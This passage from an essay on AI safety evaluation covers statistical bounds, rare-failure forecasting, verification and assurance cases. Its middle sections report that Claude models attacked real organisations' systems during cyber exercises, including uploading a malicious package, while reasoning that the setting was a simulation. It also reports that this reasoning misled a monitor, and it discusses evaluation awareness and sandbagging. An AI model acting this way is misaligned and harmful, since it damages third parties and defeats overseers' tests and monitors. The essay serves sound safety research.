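Conformal methods leave the network unchanged but give a weaker guarantee. A tester applies $m$ random changes to an input, scores each resulting output by how far it has moved, and takes the $\ell$th smallest score as the threshold. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee in terms of coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of further random changes that stay within the threshold, and confidence is the probability that the sample produces a threshold with at least the stated coverage.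 If the threshold is the largest score, the confidence for a coverage of $1 - \varepsilon$ is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$, the same formula that gives the $3/n$ bound. Lower thresholds are tighter but need more samples for the same coverage and confidence.

Hashemi and colleagues study segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. Separate statistical bounds for each pixel would together become useless as the number of pixels grows, because their chances of error can add up. In the worst case, a thousand bounds that each have a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong leave no confidence that all are right. A conformal method can avoid this problem by using one score for the entire output, but a simple box around so many numbers is loose, meaning it includes many outputs the network would not produce.

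An earlier version of their method therefore trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one. A conventional verifier computed guaranteed bounds on the small network's outputs, and sampling then bounded the difference between the two networks' outputs. On images with many changed pixels, the verifier ran out of time or memory. The 2025 version replaces the small network with a region built around sampled outputs, so it needs no extra training.

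The verifier NNV included the conformal approach as an option in the 2025 competition. Its developers, in a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, say the approach scales better to large networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees. So "verified" can mean either that no counterexample exists or that at most a small share of random changes produce one. That small share may well include the changes an attacker would choose.

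SobolBox, the competition's sampling tool, offers neither guarantee. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Many of the extra errors may involve points that violate the property only when that tolerance is allowed, but the total for the next-worst tool was 20.

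### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

For a language model that answers billions of queries, even 3 million clean tests can't rule out thousands of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model normally picks its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

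Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to argue that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $c$ and $k$. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A model that looks perfectly safe in a small test could thus fail regularly on some query after launch.

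In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted the curve to the ten riskiest queries in a sample of 100 to 1,000, then forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale), so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, had an average error of about 250. It underestimated the maximum 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

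Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which takes a single forward pass to compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts were off by only a factor of 1.5 on average. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

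The forecasts are estimates with no confidence bounds. Ten data points are too few to show whether the curve keeps its shape at larger query counts, and the researchers checked it over at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest extending the curve to billions of queries, but nobody can easily test whether it holds at that scale.

Adversarial search optimises a prompt to make the model fail. Finding one such prompt doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, and Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. A search that finds no failures may still have missed some.

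### Making rare answers common

Forecasting needs accurate elicitation probabilities, but measuring them by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs less. The paper first shows that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

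Their method is importance sampling, which also did well in Wu and Hilton's work on low probability estimation. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal values, which makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from the copy and give each harmful answer $x$ the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is its probability under the original model and $q$ its probability under the copy. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original's failure probability. To keep the copy close to the original, the researchers can blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers.

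The researchers could check this only where plain sampling finds failures, and they left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Some of their estimates are far smaller than such sampling could check. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. For the riskiest of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, it was 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher. For another model, the estimate for the original request was exactly zero, but this means only that the unsafe copy produced no harmful answer. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe copy rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low.

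A strict bound is also much weaker than the estimate. Suppose the blend gives the original model a half share for the first ten tokens and uses only the original after that. Then $p/q$ is at most 2 for each of those ten tokens and 1 afterward, so no answer can have a weight above $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If $n$ samples from the copy contain no harmful answer, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the original's failure probability is below $1{,}024 \times 3/n$, compared with $3/n$ for plain sampling.

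Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a new set. They randomly assigned 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to evaluation and the rest to simulated deployment, and the forecasts fitted well. But a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request in both parts, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests.

### Statistical certificates for language models

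Testing can certify a bound on the failure rate of a language model of any size, with a stated confidence, if someone fixes a distribution of prompts, the settings for sampling answers and a judge that recognises failures. The $3/n$ bound then applies without access to the weights. Unlike Levy and Perl's proposed certification tool, it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

Angell and colleagues don't calculate such certificates, but their data are enough to calculate some. For about 257 of the 313 requests, Olmo-3-7B, an open model, gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries each. To have 95 percent confidence in the bounds for all 313 requests at once, we can allow each bound a $0.05/313$ chance of being wrong, which changes the 3 in $3/n$ to 8.7. At that confidence level, each of the 257 requests has less than a 0.09 percent chance of producing an answer that the judge would call harmful.

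The judge in this experiment was a language model. If it catches only half the harmful answers, the true bound is twice as high, and if it misses some type of harm entirely, the certificate doesn't cover that type. The certificate also doesn't apply to other wordings of the same request, which can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Tests have to resemble use

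Every bound in this section assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Randomised smoothing satisfies this assumption for its noise, because the operator adds the noise both in testing and in use. For most other methods, the operator does not control the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

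Even a small mismatch between the test inputs and those in actual use can greatly weaken a strong bound. Suppose a system has passed 3 million tests, but one input in a thousand in actual use is of a kind the tests never included. The system might fail on all of those, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. More tests from the same distribution can't lower it. The problem is worse for a model that can tell when it is being tested, since it may then behave differently even on identical requests.

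## What must an evaluation supply where no proof is available?

A proof about a network covers every input that the specification describes, including inputs nobody would think to test. Someone has to write the specification down first, so everyone can see exactly what the proof establishes. The verifier works from the network's weights, so the network can't behave well during verification and badly afterwards.

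Nobody has a proof like this for a large language model, so its developers need substitutes for what a proof provides. For coverage, they need tests that resemble real use. Their specification is only a list of behaviours that somebody decided to look for. For independence, they need outside testers and tests that the model can't distinguish from real work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* starts from the premise that no one can test a model in every possible environment. The company relies on fixed sets of tests for known failures, on observing models during training and use, and on AI "auditors" that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. An auditor can find failures that nobody listed in advance, but only in the situations it constructs.

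### Why test conditions differ from use

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs in training or testing and those in use. It has ordinary causes, such as new users, new tools and changes in the world after testing ends. Some of the resulting failures are hard to foresee, and probably no one would have written a test for the following case. A user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

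Long tasks add to the problem. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one. This assumes that the chance stays constant, but each action changes what the agent sees next, so its thousandth action may take place in a situation that no 20-step test could have reached.

OpenAI tries to make testing closer to real use by replaying past conversations. It removes identifying details and has a new model take over partway through. When the new model uses a tool, a second language model generates the tool's response from a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. The tasks are real, but an inconsistent response can still reveal to the new model that it is in a simulation.

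Watching a model in actual use avoids this problem, but rare failures take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. A safeguard that blocks a harmful action also hides what the model would have done next.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

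A model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken the evidence from an evaluation. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects a test in 96 percent of them. The usual $3/n$ rule puts its failure rate below 0.1 percent. But if suspicion can change its behaviour, only the other 120 tests show how it behaves without suspicion, and the bound for those is 3/120, or 2.5 percent. This reading is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, and one that has the same suspicion during ordinary use may behave the same way in both settings.

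In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The judge found such a connection in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. But the LessWrong author cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates the size, or even the direction, of the effect this awareness had on the model's behaviour. The trend also appears at OpenAI, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

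It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse in tests than in production. OpenAI studied models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if the models knew they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong failure rate.

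### Taking the real world for a test

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model was given a fictional scenario and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The models handled the evidence differently. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns from points in the same transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

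Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

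AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because models can't reliably tell when they are in a simulation, which makes such reasoning less reassuring.

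Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. No earlier cybersecurity exercise had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The incidents also lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic is now adapting its evaluations to run for thousands of turns.

The company has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which an automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33 percent. In all of these runs, the model regarded at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but no one knows how to convert them into a failure rate for real use. Anthropic says that building evaluations that give a representative picture of a deployed model is an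 open research problem.

The change of explanation between July and September also shows why independence matters. Anyone can rerun a proof checker on a certificate, but outsiders normally can't examine a developer's transcripts. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to the others and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. This lets outsiders check the developer's account, though a model may still recognise an outsider's test.

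### Guaranteed safe AI

If the network is too complicated to verify, developers can try to prove something about the system around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
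- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The specification can involve probabilities, for example by requiring that an action raise the chance of a blackout by no more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. A proof that the specification is met would cover every situation the world model allows, which tests do not. The AI itself could remain opaque if a "gatekeeper" program carried out only actions that came with a valid proof.

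Runtime checks are a simpler version. The system has a main controller, which can be any network, and a backup controller that engineers understand well. A small verified program monitors the system and switches control to the backup before the main controller can do damage. This argument doesn't need to bound the network's outputs, unlike the proofs about the small neural controllers in the verification competition.

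### A bound that holds whatever the network outputs

Take a vehicle driving straight towards a wall. It is $d$ metres away and moving at speed $v$. The network can choose any acceleration the engine allows, up to $A$, and the brakes slow the vehicle at a rate $B$. Every $\tau$ seconds, the checker lets the network keep control only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}A\tau^2 + \frac{(v + A\tau)^2}{2B}.$$

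The first two terms together are the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop from the highest speed it could have reached. If the condition fails, the checker applies the brakes until the next check.

The proof that the vehicle never hits the wall uses an invariant, as the energy argument for the pendulum does. The invariant is that the vehicle always has room to stop, $d \ge v^2/(2B)$.

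1. If the network keeps control, the condition guarantees enough room to stop at the next check, even after full acceleration.
2. If the checker brakes, each metre travelled reduces the stopping distance by a metre, so there is still enough room.

By induction, a vehicle that starts with room to stop always has room to stop. With $A = 2$, $B = 5$, checks every tenth of a second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the network keeps control until the vehicle is about 11.4 metres from the wall. The proof holds for a network of any size, even one trained to hit the wall, and retraining the network doesn't affect it.

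The guarantee also covers only crashes. If a network always accelerated, the checker would prevent a crash, but the ride would still be very uncomfortable. The method also needs a safe fallback. For a car, this can be stopping, but an aircraft's backup controller would have to keep flying because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

For software agents, the closest equivalent is a limit on access. A program with no internet connection can't upload anything to a public repository, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Isolation depends on how the computers are configured, so it should be far easier to verify than anything about the model, as long as someone checks the configuration actually in use.

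AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests after its own incident. It resumed most testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The access controls can in principle be proved correct, but monitoring often can't be, because one language model now commonly reviews the actions and reasoning of another, and the reviewer is as hard to verify as the model it reviews.

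### Unmodelled physics and missing specifications

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs of this kind guarantee less than they appear to. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the physical world can differ from that model in ways nobody accounted for.

Suppose the road is icy and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 1 metre per second squared, instead of the 5 that the proof assumes for $B$. If the checker starts braking 11 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, the vehicle hits the wall at almost 9 metres per second, even though the proof is valid for the assumed value of $B$.

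One reply is to use the pessimistic value in the model. With $B = 1$, the proof also covers ice, but the checker takes over at 53 metres, more than four times as far away, which makes the vehicle less useful. For a system in which hundreds of things can go wrong at once, assuming the worst about all of them might leave it unable to do anything.

Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas, includes runtime monitoring of whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. This helps if the warning comes early enough. If a vehicle first detects the ice when it brakes for the wall, the warning is too late, so the vehicle would need to test its brakes beforehand.

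Another option is to choose problems where the model is close to the real system. Software is the obvious case, since a program is already a mathematical object, although it still runs on physical hardware. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

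Dickson's other objection is that the harms people most fear from AI have no specification. "Don't hit the wall" is easy to formalise, but a vehicle that parks on a railway crossing satisfies it. No one has a formula for honesty, manipulation, or every way an agent might hurt someone. Ammann's programme includes tools to help people state their requirements and spot hidden assumptions, and research on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. These might produce much better specifications for a power grid, but they don't yet provide one for honesty.

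Both objections are strong against a guarantee that a general-purpose AI will do no harm in the world, but much weaker against a proof about one component with a precisely defined task. The programme has recently moved toward proofs of this narrower kind.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

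ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI models for the programme because of two years of rapid AI progress. The programme's director at the time, David "davidad" Dalrymple, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though the existing projects continue, and made cybersecurity its first priority.

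Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, thinks the programme's larger political aim, a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, is less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, for instance by helping AI agents write software that comes with proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several active theory projects relevant to neural networks, including one on certifying AI agents and one on the mathematical foundations of verified machine learning. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

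This is a sensible response to what AI can now do, but it puts most of the effort into verifying what AI systems produce and much less into verifying the systems themselves.

### What cheaper proofs change

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

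Formal proof used to take so much work that few projects could use it. Ammann notes that the effort of verifying software has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and AI could change this. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small checker can confirm its proof that a program is correct, as with a verifier's certificates. Dalrymple points out that such a checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case.

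For networks, AI helps most clearly by finding certificates. Checking a Lyapunov function is usually much easier than finding one, so an AI can do the search and leave the final check to a simple program. AI agents can also write better verifiers, as Vibecheck showed in the 2026 competition.

Using AI to write proofs does not supply the missing specifications. An AI can propose a formal definition of honesty, but a person still has to judge whether it captures what people mean. If the definition is wrong, the proof is worthless, however carefully a machine checks it. Ammann writes that when AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

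Worst-case hardness also remains. Some true properties of ReLU networks probably have no short proof for any mathematician, human or artificial, to find. Skill at proving theorems wouldn't help with the SHA-256 network either, unless it led to a way of breaking the hash function.

The 15,000-page proof is an unusually favourable example because mathematicians had already stated the theorem precisely and worked out why it was true. The agents turned their argument into a form that a computer could check. A trained language model comes with no such argument. Some useful properties of trained networks may still have short proofs, and AI makes searching for them much easier, but whether those proofs exist depends on the networks themselves.

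### Assembling an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The vehicle's case would include a proof that the checker prevents a crash if the brakes deliver at least the rate $B$. Tests of many brakes would provide statistical evidence that they do. Engineers also understand why brakes work badly on ice, so they can say where those test results stop applying. The case would still rest on an assumption, for instance that nobody will drive the vehicle in winter.

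Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concludes that the risk of Claude Opus 4, a frontier model, contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low, though not completely negligible. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Because these judgments weren't enough by themselves, the company also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time.

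The table lists the main claims that such a case needs for a current model, and the support available for each.

| Claim | Available evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent dangerous goals | Audits, records of training and use, readings of internal activity | Statistics and a partial understanding of the mechanism |
| It can't carry out complex sabotage unnoticed | Tests of its abilities | Statistics, and the assumption that it is trying its best |
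| Monitors would catch an attempt | Runs of the monitors on recorded or staged attempts | Statistics |
| It can't reach systems it has no permission to use | Access controls and checks of their configuration | Proof in principle, but often testing and assumption |
| Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use | Comparisons between tests and production | Mostly assumption |

No entry is a proof about the network. The only claim that could be supported by proof is about ordinary software, and the 2026 incidents happened where that software was misconfigured.

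Understanding a model's mechanism so far makes only a limited contribution to an evaluation. In the Mythos 5 investigation, readings of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state. Such evidence can support or cast doubt on a conclusion that rests mainly on behaviour. It can't yet show where the test results stop applying, as the engineers' knowledge of ice does for the brakes.

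The statistical entries all depend on the last row. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats evaluation awareness as a threat to several parts of the argument. A model that recognises a test might hide bad behaviour. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse on a test of dangerous abilities. And if it understands its monitoring better than people realise, it might find gaps in that monitoring.

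Anthropic responds by maintaining parallel lines of argument, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. As with redundant programs, this helps less if the arguments can fail together. If two arguments are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time. But if half of each one's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a model that recognises every test, both are wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

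The Mythos 5 incident shows how two failures can share a cause. Anthropic later checked the transcript with part of the monitoring system described in its August 2026 risk report, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's reasoning about being in a simulation had misled the monitor as well. When researchers removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The same faulty reasoning had accompanied the attack and got it past the monitor, though an assurance case might have treated these as separate failures. Other monitors, which Anthropic built to stop models from leaving their test environments, caught the behaviour reliably.

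Monitoring may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A detection rate measured on one model is therefore poor evidence about the next, and OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. Most of an assurance case for a frontier model has to be rebuilt with each release. By contrast, the proof about the vehicle's checker would remain valid with any new network, as long as the brakes still worked.
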